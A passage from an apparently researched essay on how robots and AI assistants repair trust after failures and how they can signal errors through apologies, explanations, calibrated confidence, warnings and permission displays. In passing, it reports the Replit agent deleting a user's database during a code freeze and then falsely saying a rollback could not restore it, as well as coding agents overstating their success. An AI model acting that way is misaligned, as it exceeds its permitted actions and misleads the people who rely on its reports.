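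Although the average effect is small, individual effects can be large. In one experiment, a robot's promise did little to restore trust when it came right after the mistake, but a lot when it came moments later, as people were deciding whether to follow the robot again. Most of this research is about robots, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a chatbot that gets a citation wrong.

### Four responses to a wrong box

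Esterwood and Robert test these responses in a virtual warehouse, where a person and a robot load ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picks a box and the person checks its serial number against a display. A correct box earns the team a point and a wrong one costs a point. The researchers program the robot to pick a few wrong boxes and then comment on the mistake. University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the wording from one such experiment, and Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, explains how each response might work:

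| Response | What the robot says | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The person forgives the robot |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The person blames something else |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The person understands what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The person thinks about the future instead of the mistake |

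None of these statements makes the next box more likely to be right. The denial is false, and the explanation names the mistake without its cause. Even if such an explanation works no better than an apology, one that identifies the cause might work better.

### Failures of competence and integrity

Research on people suggests that the best response to a failure depends on its cause. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, where someone lacked the skill or knowledge needed. A denial worked better after a failure of integrity, where someone broke a principle they should have kept.

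Participants in that research played hiring managers and watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Some heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules, and others that the accountant had done it on purpose. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) explains the result by the different ways people weigh good and bad evidence. A mathematician who solves a hard problem is still a good mathematician after a slip in addition, so admitting the slip does little harm to trust. But people remember a student for the one exam she cheated on, so admitting to cheating does a lot of harm, while a denial at least leaves some doubt.

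This reasoning applies better to people than to a jagged AI system. The mathematician can add, but a model that proves a theorem and then miscounts the mugs in a photograph may be unable to count them. An apology that makes the failure sound like a slip would then mislead the user.

Sebo and colleagues tested the distinction on a robot by having 82 people play a tablet game against it. Both players shot asteroids for points, and now and then one of them received a power-up. They could use it to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. The robot promised not to freeze the participant and then did so in the next round. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested incompetence, or celebrated, which suggested bad faith. After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. Participants received a power-up of their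 own in the following round and could take revenge:

| Robot's reaction | Robot's statement after the round | Participants who froze the robot at the first chance | Trust rating after the game (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% | 3.54 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% | 2.73 |
| Celebration | Apology | 30% | 2.88 |
| Celebration | Denial | 60% | Not significantly different from the others |

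The ratings partly match the research on people. An apology for the wrong button earned significantly more trust than a denial. After a celebration, a denial earned slightly more trust than an apology, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But participants were most likely to retaliate when the robot had celebrated and then denied everything. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated on impulse and gave a calmer judgement in the questionnaire. By the second power-up, the difference between the "wrong button" and celebration groups had disappeared.

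Freezing the robot is also an odd measure of trust. Freezing it usually earned fewer points than blasting asteroids, so some participants gave up points to get even, and someone can want revenge on a machine without doubting its ability. The experiment had no group in which the robot stayed silent after the round, so it can show that one response did better than another, but not that any of them repaired trust. Even the highest average rating was below the middle of the scale.

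Other experiments confirm that the kind of failure matters for machines, though not always in the way that research on people predicts. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that failures of integrity damaged people's moral trust in a robot more, while failures of competence damaged trust in its performance more. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both kinds of failure. Kox (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of a partner's trustworthiness, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only people's belief in its ability, whether the partner was a human or a robot. Zhang (2021), however, compared responses to three kinds of technical failure in an online experiment and found that the distinction drawn from research on people explained only part of the results.

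Users of AI products often can't tell which kind of failure they have seen. When the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, it might have failed to apply the instruction to freeze changes, or it might have disregarded it. An apology suits the first case much better than the second, but neither the user nor whoever writes the apology can be sure which one happened.

### When the robot keeps making mistakes

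Most people who use an AI system will see it fail more than once, and a second apology may not work as well as the first. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), a robot made three mistakes and gave the same type of response after each one. No type of response fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective.

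Esterwood divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, which roughly means caring about the other person's interests. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence but not in its ability or integrity. Their doubts about its ability seem fair, because the robot had been wrong about three boxes out of ten.

In *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), Robert interprets the result from 240 participants as support for the saying "three strikes and you're out". The experiment does not establish a limit of three, because the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end. Trust might have been beyond repair after the first mistake, or it might have recovered later if the robot had started getting every box right. The researchers also had no ratings from before the first mistake, so they could not tell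 how far any individual's view of the robot had fallen.

An earlier experiment, Esterwood and Robert's *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), measured trust after each of three mistakes by a robot. The robot's responses made a significant difference only after the second mistake. This result fits neither the idea that words work best at first nor the idea that they work best once trust is low, so it may be due to chance. Promises were the only response whose effect depended significantly on how positively people already felt about robots.

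A promise is riskier than an apology because the next failure breaks it. In *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), Nesset and colleagues found that trust fell significantly when a robot broke a promise, compared with when it had given a general apology. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe the loss as even larger than when the robot had not responded to its failure. But they also cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. Whether a promise is the best or worst response may therefore depend on whether the robot keeps it. The maker of a language model can seldom know whether the model will keep a promise, since it may fail on a slightly different question an hour later.

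Tabatabaei and colleagues studied repeated failures with a real robot arm instead of a virtual one. Each of their 54 participants solved six picture puzzles with the robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. It repeated the same failure for 18 participants and failed in a different way each time for the other 36.

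The robot also responded differently each time. Once it carried on as if nothing had happened. Once it apologised vaguely, saying that something might have gone wrong, and invited the person to fix it. Once it correctly named its mistake, apologised, and corrected the error if it had misplaced or dropped the piece.

Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, but later failures did not lower it much further. The conditions were fairly gentle, though, because the robot completed a puzzle without mistakes between failures and the researchers had warned participants that it might make minor errors. Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw one kind of mistake and people who saw three. Participants did see the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind than when it repeated the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third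 failure. An AI assistant that fails in many unrelated ways could also seem less intelligent, although this experiment offers only slight evidence for that.

When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. They did not trust it significantly more when it correctly diagnosed and fixed the problem than when it apologized vaguely and left the repair to them, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. When the robot froze and then recovered on its own, its response made no clear difference to trust.

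### Does timing matter?

A robot's apology may work better when the robot next needs someone's trust than immediately after its mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested this online with 319 people in a virtual office. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or with a pointless detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow signs to a marked exit about as far away.

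After a direct route, 71% followed the robot in the emergency. After a detour and no further message, only 24% did. The other participants also saw the robot take the detour, but most of them received a message in a speech bubble:

| When the message appeared | What the robot said | Did significantly more people follow it than after a detour alone? |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching the meeting room | It was very sorry the trip had taken so long | No |
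| On reaching the meeting room | It promised to be a better guide next time | No |
| During the emergency | It was very sorry the trip had taken so long | Yes |
| During the emergency | It promised to be a better guide this time | Yes |
| During the emergency | "This exit is closer." | Yes |
| During the emergency | Nothing (an empty speech bubble) | No |

*When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that, for apologies and promises combined, 40% of participants followed the robot after an early message and 79% after a late one. Late messages restored the rate to about that of a robot that had never taken a detour.

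Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" sounds empty because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" applies to a decision the person is already facing. People had not forgotten the early messages, since the researchers excluded anyone who could not say afterwards what the robot had told them.

The evidence that timing matters is weaker than the title suggests. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant. Early messages may also have helped a little, since 40% is well above 24% and the two early groups, with only 25 and 34 people, may have been too small to show a clear effect.

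Excluding people who forgot the message also made the groups harder to compare. Judging by the group sizes, it removed about two-fifths of the people who saw a speech bubble and hardly anyone who didn't. People who remembered what the robot said during a fire were probably looking at it, and may have been more likely to follow it anyway. This can hardly explain the whole effect, because the group with the empty bubble shrank too and did not follow the robot significantly more. But in the follow-up experiment that *When Should a Robot Apologize?* reports, attention strongly influenced whether people followed the robot, and late messages again worked better than early ones. Without an emergency, people's choices looked almost random.

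An explanation given at the time can also work, but slowly. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player could not see. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both versions. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

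| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason for the refusal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust at first fell by nearly the same amount whether or not players knew the reason for the refusal. Over the next few fires, players who knew the reason regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others regained only about half. Measuring trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have made explanations seem useless.

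The result on a longer questionnaire was weaker. From before the game to after it, the average score fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. The two drops are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. "I'm busy" is also a curt reply to someone in a burning building, which may have slowed recovery in the group that received it.

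Webb and colleagues' players who heard the explanation also rated the robot's integrity higher after the game than before it. Kox, however, found that explaining a choice did not restore perceptions of integrity. The results may differ because the robot in Webb and colleagues' game was getting someone out of a fire first, a reason that is hard to resent.

### Apologies from chatbots

Chatbots apologise readily, and people generally prefer an apology that explains the mistake. In Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues' *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice, and repeatedly chose between two of three apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged how the mistake might affect Alice, and an explanatory one gave its cause. The chatbot made three kinds of mistake:

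| Mistake | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a confusing time for a booking | It had not accounted for the time zone | The mix-up might have caused inconvenience |
| Suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving | Its training data contains stereotypes | Biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices |
| Cited an article that does not exist | It writes from patterns in its training data without checking | False citations waste time and raise doubts about academic honesty |

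People favoured the empathic apology after the biased career advice but had no clear preference after the invented article. They were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the booking mistake than after either of the other errors.

These choices show which apology people prefer, but not whether any apology restores trust. Every conversation included an apology and a successful correction, and Alice was always satisfied, so there was no conversation without an apology for comparison. The participants had not lost any time to the mistakes and never had to decide whether to use the chatbot again.

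The explanation for the invented article also gives Alice good reason to be careful. If the chatbot writes citations without checking them, the replacement it offers could be invented too. In the experiment the replacement was real, but a sensible user would look it up. An honest explanation can be useful because it *lowers* trust in part of what a system does, yet it would be scored as a failure if a study's only measure of success were rising trust.

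### Why do the results conflict?

In a 2022 review of earlier experiments, Esterwood and Robert found three in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. Researchers have tested apologies in quite different situations. It is much easier to repair trust by apologizing for one detour in an otherwise uneventful game than by apologizing for a third wrong box, when the person has already seen that the first two apologies changed nothing.

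The choice of measure also matters. Robinette and colleagues recorded which way people ran, Webb and colleagues asked for a number, and Ashktorab and colleagues asked which text people preferred. In an earlier experiment by Robinette's group, people's decisions to follow the robot closely matched whether they said they trusted it. In Sebo and colleagues' game, behaviour and stated trust did not match, perhaps because the behaviour measured was taking revenge rather than accepting help.

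Nobody in the virtual office was at risk from a fire, and people can respond very differently when the danger seems real. The electronics news site I-Connect007 reports that when Robinette and other researchers staged an emergency with a real robot, all the volunteers followed it, even if it had performed badly before. The researchers suggest that people under pressure saw the robot as an authority. An apology could not have increased the number who followed it, and the volunteers trusted the robot more than it deserved.

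The effect of the words also depends on who hears them and what kind of machine says them. According to *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, apologies and denials work better on people who believe that a robot can have conscious experiences, possibly because they find the robot more sincere. In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse study, a robot that looked human seemed less honest after an apology, denial or promise than a machine-like robot that said the same thing. It isn't clear which of these robots a chatbot resembles more, since it has no body but writes fluently about regret. The pooled experiments all studied robots, so their small average effect is only a rough guide to how chatbot users will respond.

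### Trust without better performance

The main objection to verbal trust repair is that it can work without making the system any more reliable. An apology from a person carries some information because it is embarrassing and commits them to doing better. A language model can apologise after every mistake without either consequence. If reliable and unreliable systems apologise equally often, an apology is no evidence of which kind the user has, and any trust it restores comes from the wording. A company can improve wording more cheaply than it can improve a model. If it tests several apologies and keeps the one after which most users stay, it may end up with the most persuasive apology rather than the most informative.

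Several of the experiments support this objection. A robot that had just led people astray persuaded them to follow it by saying "This exit is closer." Its exit was about as far away as the marked one, but they did not check. Tabatabaei and colleagues' participants gave about as much credit for a vague apology as for a correct diagnosis. In Sebo and colleagues' game, the robot that celebrated and then denied pressing the button was plainly lying. Yet people who heard that denial agreed less strongly that the robot had lied to them (5.05 out of 7) than people who heard an honest apology for the same act (6.50).

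Restoring trust without correcting the fault causes over-reliance. Lower trust after a failure can protect the user by making her check the next answer, and a well-written apology may remove that caution. The maker would help her more by correcting the fault.

But trust can also fall too far. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments abandoned a statistical model that forecast better than they did. Even an empty apology would have earned them money if it had persuaded them to keep using the model. Webb and colleagues' robot behaved identically whether or not it gave a reason. Players who heard only "I'm busy" could not know that it was saving someone, so at least part of their lasting distrust was undeserved. The other players heard a true explanation, which gave them a better idea of when the robot would come.

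An accurate explanation can do something that an apology can't, which is to show the user where the system is reliable. Suppose an office worker uses an AI assistant to copy 100 figures from documents, 60 of them typed and 40 scanned. It copies 98% of the typed figures correctly but only 60% of the scanned ones. She gets 90% of either kind right by herself. After she notices a mistake, her results depend on what she hears and how she reacts. The numbers are invented:

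| What the assistant says | What she does next | Correct figures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copies everything herself | 90 |
| It is very sorry | Uses the assistant for everything again | 83 |
| It often misreads scans, which is true | Uses the assistant for typed figures only | 95 |
| It often misreads typed text, which is false | Uses the assistant for scanned figures only | 78 |

The apology restores the most trust but leaves her worse off than silence. The true explanation gives the best result and the false one the worst. A single trust rating would not show this. She would probably rate the assistant highest after the apology, when she is using it for scans she reads better herself.

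The reply to the objection therefore depends on the explanation being right, and a system's explanation of its own failure may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore his data. In the experiments with robots and chatbots, the researchers knew the cause of each mistake because they had planned it, and they wrote the explanation themselves. A language model that explains a wrong answer may give a plausible cause instead of the real one, and the user usually can't tell the difference.

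To tell deserved trust from misplaced trust, researchers must measure how often the system is right on each kind of task, how well people do without it, and which of its answers they accept after an apology, explanation or promise. A good message should lead people to accept more of the right answers without accepting more of the wrong ones. Researchers should also give the same message to two groups, one whose system has improved since the failure and one whose system hasn't. If reliance rises equally in both groups and stays equally high over many later tasks, people are responding to the message rather than to the system's performance.

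Robinette and colleagues' virtual fire experiment could become such a test with small changes. In the original design, both exits were about equally far away, so following the robot was neither a good nor a bad choice. The researchers could make the robot's exit much closer for half of the participants and much farther for the other half, and put a floor plan on the wall. If "This exit is closer" persuaded as many people when it was false as when it was true, the message would have restored trust in the robot while sending some people the longer way out.

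## Can a system warn people before it fails?

A system can show people exactly what state it is in, but it can only estimate which of its answers are wrong. The software behind an AI assistant already records which model is answering and what an agent is allowed to change, so the maker only has to display this information. The software has no record of which questions the model will get wrong, so a warning about the model's limits is a prediction that can miss failures or raise false alarms.

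| Measure | What the user learns | Helps with hidden state? | Helps with unexpected limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | How likely this answer is to be right | No | Yes, if the estimate is good |
| The same warning on every answer | That the system can be wrong | No | Hardly |
| Declining or handing over | That the system won't attempt this task | No | Yes, if it declines the right tasks |
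| Display of model, version and permissions | What is active now | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Compatible updates | Nothing new, but old lessons stay true | Partly, as a new version can be a hidden change | Yes, for limits the user already knows |
| Capability profile | Which kinds of task the system does well | No | Partly |
| Practice | When the system tends to fail | Yes, if the training covers it | Yes, if the pattern is simple |

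### Stated uncertainty

Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and state a confidence with every answer. The numbers are invented:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 |
| B | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 |
| C | 99% on 80 answers, 90% on the other 20 | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 |

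A and B are calibrated: their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But A's figure doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. With B, she can find 16 of the 20 mistakes by checking 20 answers. C is overconfident, but its lower figure, 90%, marks the same 20 answers, so it is just as useful to someone who has learned that those answers are usually wrong.

Researchers use a score called AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A scores 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and B and C both score 0.875.

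A model can contain useful information about its errors that never reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calculated three models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. This internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people judged how likely each answer was to be right after reading the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was only about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

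The researchers also had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers judged the answers more accurately when the analysis included only cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. But their final answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most readers lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to people who can check it, such as a programmer who can run the code.

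Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such wording on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge:

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
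| "It's not clear, but..." on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not measured |

Only the first-person hedge made a significant difference compared with unhedged answers. It also made people less keen to use the system, so a company may have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best. People without AI did slightly better than the other groups, and nearly all of them searched the internet themselves.

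Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was right. Hedging still helped because the system was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was worthwhile. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects held for a better system, random hedging would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to fix that threshold, but a good system clearly needs to hedge on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

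The exact wording matters too, even among phrases a developer could easily treat as synonyms. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's".

### Do current models signal their own errors?

How well models signalled their errors in 2026 depended heavily on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models work as agents on difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested had an average above 0.60, partly because agents kept dropping one line of search for another. On one set of questions, they changed direction in 87% of runs, 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence halfway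 may therefore reflect a search the agent is about to abandon. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening midway.

Coding agents did much worse, even when they judged finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked each of three models to review its own solutions to 100 programming tasks:

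| Model | Success it predicted | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The difference may arise because a search agent's notes usually show whether it found a matching fact, while plausible code may look the same whether or not it works.

Telling the reviewing agent to find bugs made its predictions less overconfident, but not always more useful. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working solutions and 12 for faulty ones. This made its estimates more accurate on average, which simple arithmetic could also have done, but the model was no better at identifying faulty code. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty code than for working code, though chance could explain the difference. The companies behind all three models have since released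 stronger ones.

Users can't safely compare confidence between models either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task, matching answers to their writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 67%. Three other models did about as well as guessing, but their stated confidence was 73% to 88%. Someone who chose the most confident model would have picked one of those three.

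*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports another test, with models from six companies, in which none declined to answer when it did not know. A provisional re-marking reduced the number of wrong answers, but the models had stated confidence above 80 out of 100 in about half of those that remained.

It isn't clear whether makers should use a model's stated confidence or measure its internal signals. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes research in which internal signals influenced whether models declined to answer. It also describes research in which models' stated confidence did not guide this decision, even when the penalties for wrong answers made declining the best choice. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, stated confidence beat measures based on word probabilities. Makers would have to test both on their own products.

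Asking an assistant about its weaknesses in general seems less promising. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that leading models' predictions of their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. An assistant that lists its weak points may be describing what AI assistants tend to get wrong. In that case, a user won't learn from the list whether this one can count the mugs in her photograph.

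### Why people stop reading warnings

The notice "AI can make mistakes" under every answer is true but doesn't help people choose which answers to check. People also soon stop reading it. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer security, cites an experiment in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Psychologists call this weaker response to repetition habituation. *When information security depends on font size* points out that habituation can even affect a warning people have never seen if it looks like familiar ones. A warning about a specific danger should therefore look different from the standing notice.

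Some people may take a disclaimer as a reason to trust the system. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short pieces of advice with disclaimers in different places or none at all. One participant commented that the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which raised their confidence in it. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But this measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for a bold one.

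Warning only about doubtful answers is better, but false alarms become a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a system gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, and its warnings catch 80% of the wrong answers but also flag 5% of the right ones. It issues 65 warnings, and 16 of them, about one in four, are justified. If the maker then improves the model so that it gets only 5 answers wrong, the same method issues about 54 warnings, and only 4 are justified. Users of the better model have more reason to ignore its warnings, unless the maker also improves the warnings.

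Agents that ask permission before each action create the same problem. Of 16 users described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts, particularly under time pressure. A long record of approvals therefore doesn't prove that someone trusts the agent.

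People may also check an agent's finished work less thoroughly over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

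### Declining and handing over

Declining helps when a wrong answer costs the user more than no answer, and when the system can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Take assistant B from the earlier example. It can answer all 100 questions, or decline the 20 on which its confidence is only 20%. If a right answer is worth 1 point and declining is worth nothing, the totals are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answers everything | Declines the 20 doubtful questions |
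|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 78 | 75.6 |
| 1 point | 60 | 72 |
| 4 points | 0 | 60 |

Four of the 20 refusals are needless, because B would have got those questions right. They matter when mistakes are cheap, as with ideas for a birthday speech, but hardly at all with a drug dose. In general, if a wrong answer costs c points, a calibrated system should answer only when its confidence is above:

`c / (1 + c)`

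This gives a threshold of 50% when a mistake loses 1 point and 80% when it loses 4. The maker rarely knows how much a mistake matters to a particular user, so a single threshold will be too high for some people and too low for others.

A system that is unsure of an answer can give it with a clear warning or decline to answer. A warning leaves the decision to the user, which suits someone who can check the answer. Declining protects people who would ignore the warning. That risk is real, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI gave wrong answers with a first-person hedge, participants still got about 48% of those questions wrong.

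Leading models have become much better at balancing knowledge and caution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a revised test that leaves out questions most models had mastered.

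Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon does so in only 4% of such cases. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a useless system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

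Handing a question to a more suitable system partly avoids this drawback. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could decline a task it does badly and recommend another model, or do the task and explain why a second opinion might help. Both options require the model to recognise where it is weak, and the evidence on models' self-descriptions gives little reason to expect that it can do so without outside tests.

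### Showing what is active

The most direct remedy for hidden state is to display it, because this doesn't depend on predicting errors. A developer can use model checking to find which changes users need to be told about, then show which model is answering and how much reasoning effort it is using. The effort setting is also a clue to ability, since Gemini 4 Carbon solved far fewer mathematical problems reliably at low effort. But users need to know about this link between effort and reliability for the label to help them judge ability.

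A model's name may not be enough warning either. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, unlike Claude Fable 5, answers biology and chemistry questions itself. A biologist who has learned how one model handles these questions will therefore be wrong about the other.

For agents, the display should cover permissions. Some coding tools let users approve one action or grant permission for a whole session. Session-long permission is a mode because the same command now runs without a prompt, which may surprise a user who has forgotten granting it. Prompts also need to show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code hidden in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. Such a prompt might have stopped Replit's agent from deleting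 Jason Lemkin's database if the software had required one during the freeze.

*Options, Not Clicks* tests ConLeash, a system that combines visible limits with fewer prompts. Users set a boundary, such as a folder the agent must stay inside, and ConLeash asks them again only when an action would cross it. Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, though the test had only 16 participants. A boundary doesn't prevent every surprise. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several people had seen agents do more than they had asked without leaving the permitted area.

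### Updates that keep old lessons true

An update can make a system more accurate and still surprise its users, as it did the players in the factory game. Bansal and colleagues therefore propose that developers measure how many of the old version's right answers survive:

`compatibility = answers both versions get right / answers the old version got right`

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85, but only 72 cases are right in both. Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, but 8 of the 15 are in cases the old version got right. A user who has learned to check only the cases where the old version failed will miss all eight.

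The penalty for new errors that Bansal and colleagues tested is an extra term in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

`new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right`

A larger λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily during training. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but this also tends to make it copy the old one's mistakes.

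A new mistake matters less if the user always checks that kind of answer anyway. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) uses this idea to tailor the penalty for new mistakes to particular users, aiming to lose less accuracy. That is harder for a chatbot maker that gives everyone the same model.

Makers can also tell users what an update has changed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a good explanation could make a partly incompatible update acceptable, but they did not test this. An announcement that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% could encourage users to check less, just when the system has started making different mistakes. Players in the factory game would have learned more from a note that Marvin now fails on small red circles.

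### Profiles, tutorials and forewarning

Morris and colleagues suggest putting their proposed profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses in its system card. Few ordinary users would find it there, since the card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long. They also propose short tutorials in which people see the model succeed at some tasks and fail at others. But they didn't test either idea on users, and they admit that such information might confuse people. Their sample profile covers five tasks, and only two of them have real measurements.

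Even an accurate profile could mislead someone who can't tell which category her question belongs to. The car-wash question looks like everyday advice, so a high score for everyday advice would make the wrong answer more convincing. Gans showed that users gain a lot from seeing the gaps in a model's knowledge, but a category score is an average that hides those gaps. A profile can also go out of date within months, or describe a model that behaves differently in the user's own product. Morris and colleagues recognise part of this problem and propose comparing the benchmark profile with the unevenness users experience.

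The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues included what amounted to a short tutorial. Before seeing the result of each of the ten attempts, participants predicted whether it would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct guess. They learned something from this, since seeing more errors led to lower bids. But because everyone saw the demonstrations, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

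Presenting an AI as unlike a person may be an easy way to warn people that it can fail. Fewer people handed it every task when Dreyfuss and Raux described it as a "black box". More specific warnings can help a great deal. Pilots in Landman and colleagues' simulator recovered better from a stall when they knew it was coming. But a maker can give such a warning only for failures it can predict.

Practice has a clear advantage over everyday use because the maker can choose tasks with known answers, so the user finds out about every mistake, as players of the factory game did. A tutorial for a language model can only include failures that the maker has already found, and the maker will probably try to fix those in the next version. The tutorial would then need to change with the model, or it would teach people to distrust answers that are now right.

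## What should happen after a system has failed?

After a system has failed, someone has to limit the damage, help the user understand what happened, and decide how much to use the system from then on. Warnings don't catch every failure, so a product needs a plan for all three. One can succeed while the others fail. Restoring a deleted file, for example, does not explain why an agent deleted it or stop the agent from deleting it again.

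### One wrong folder

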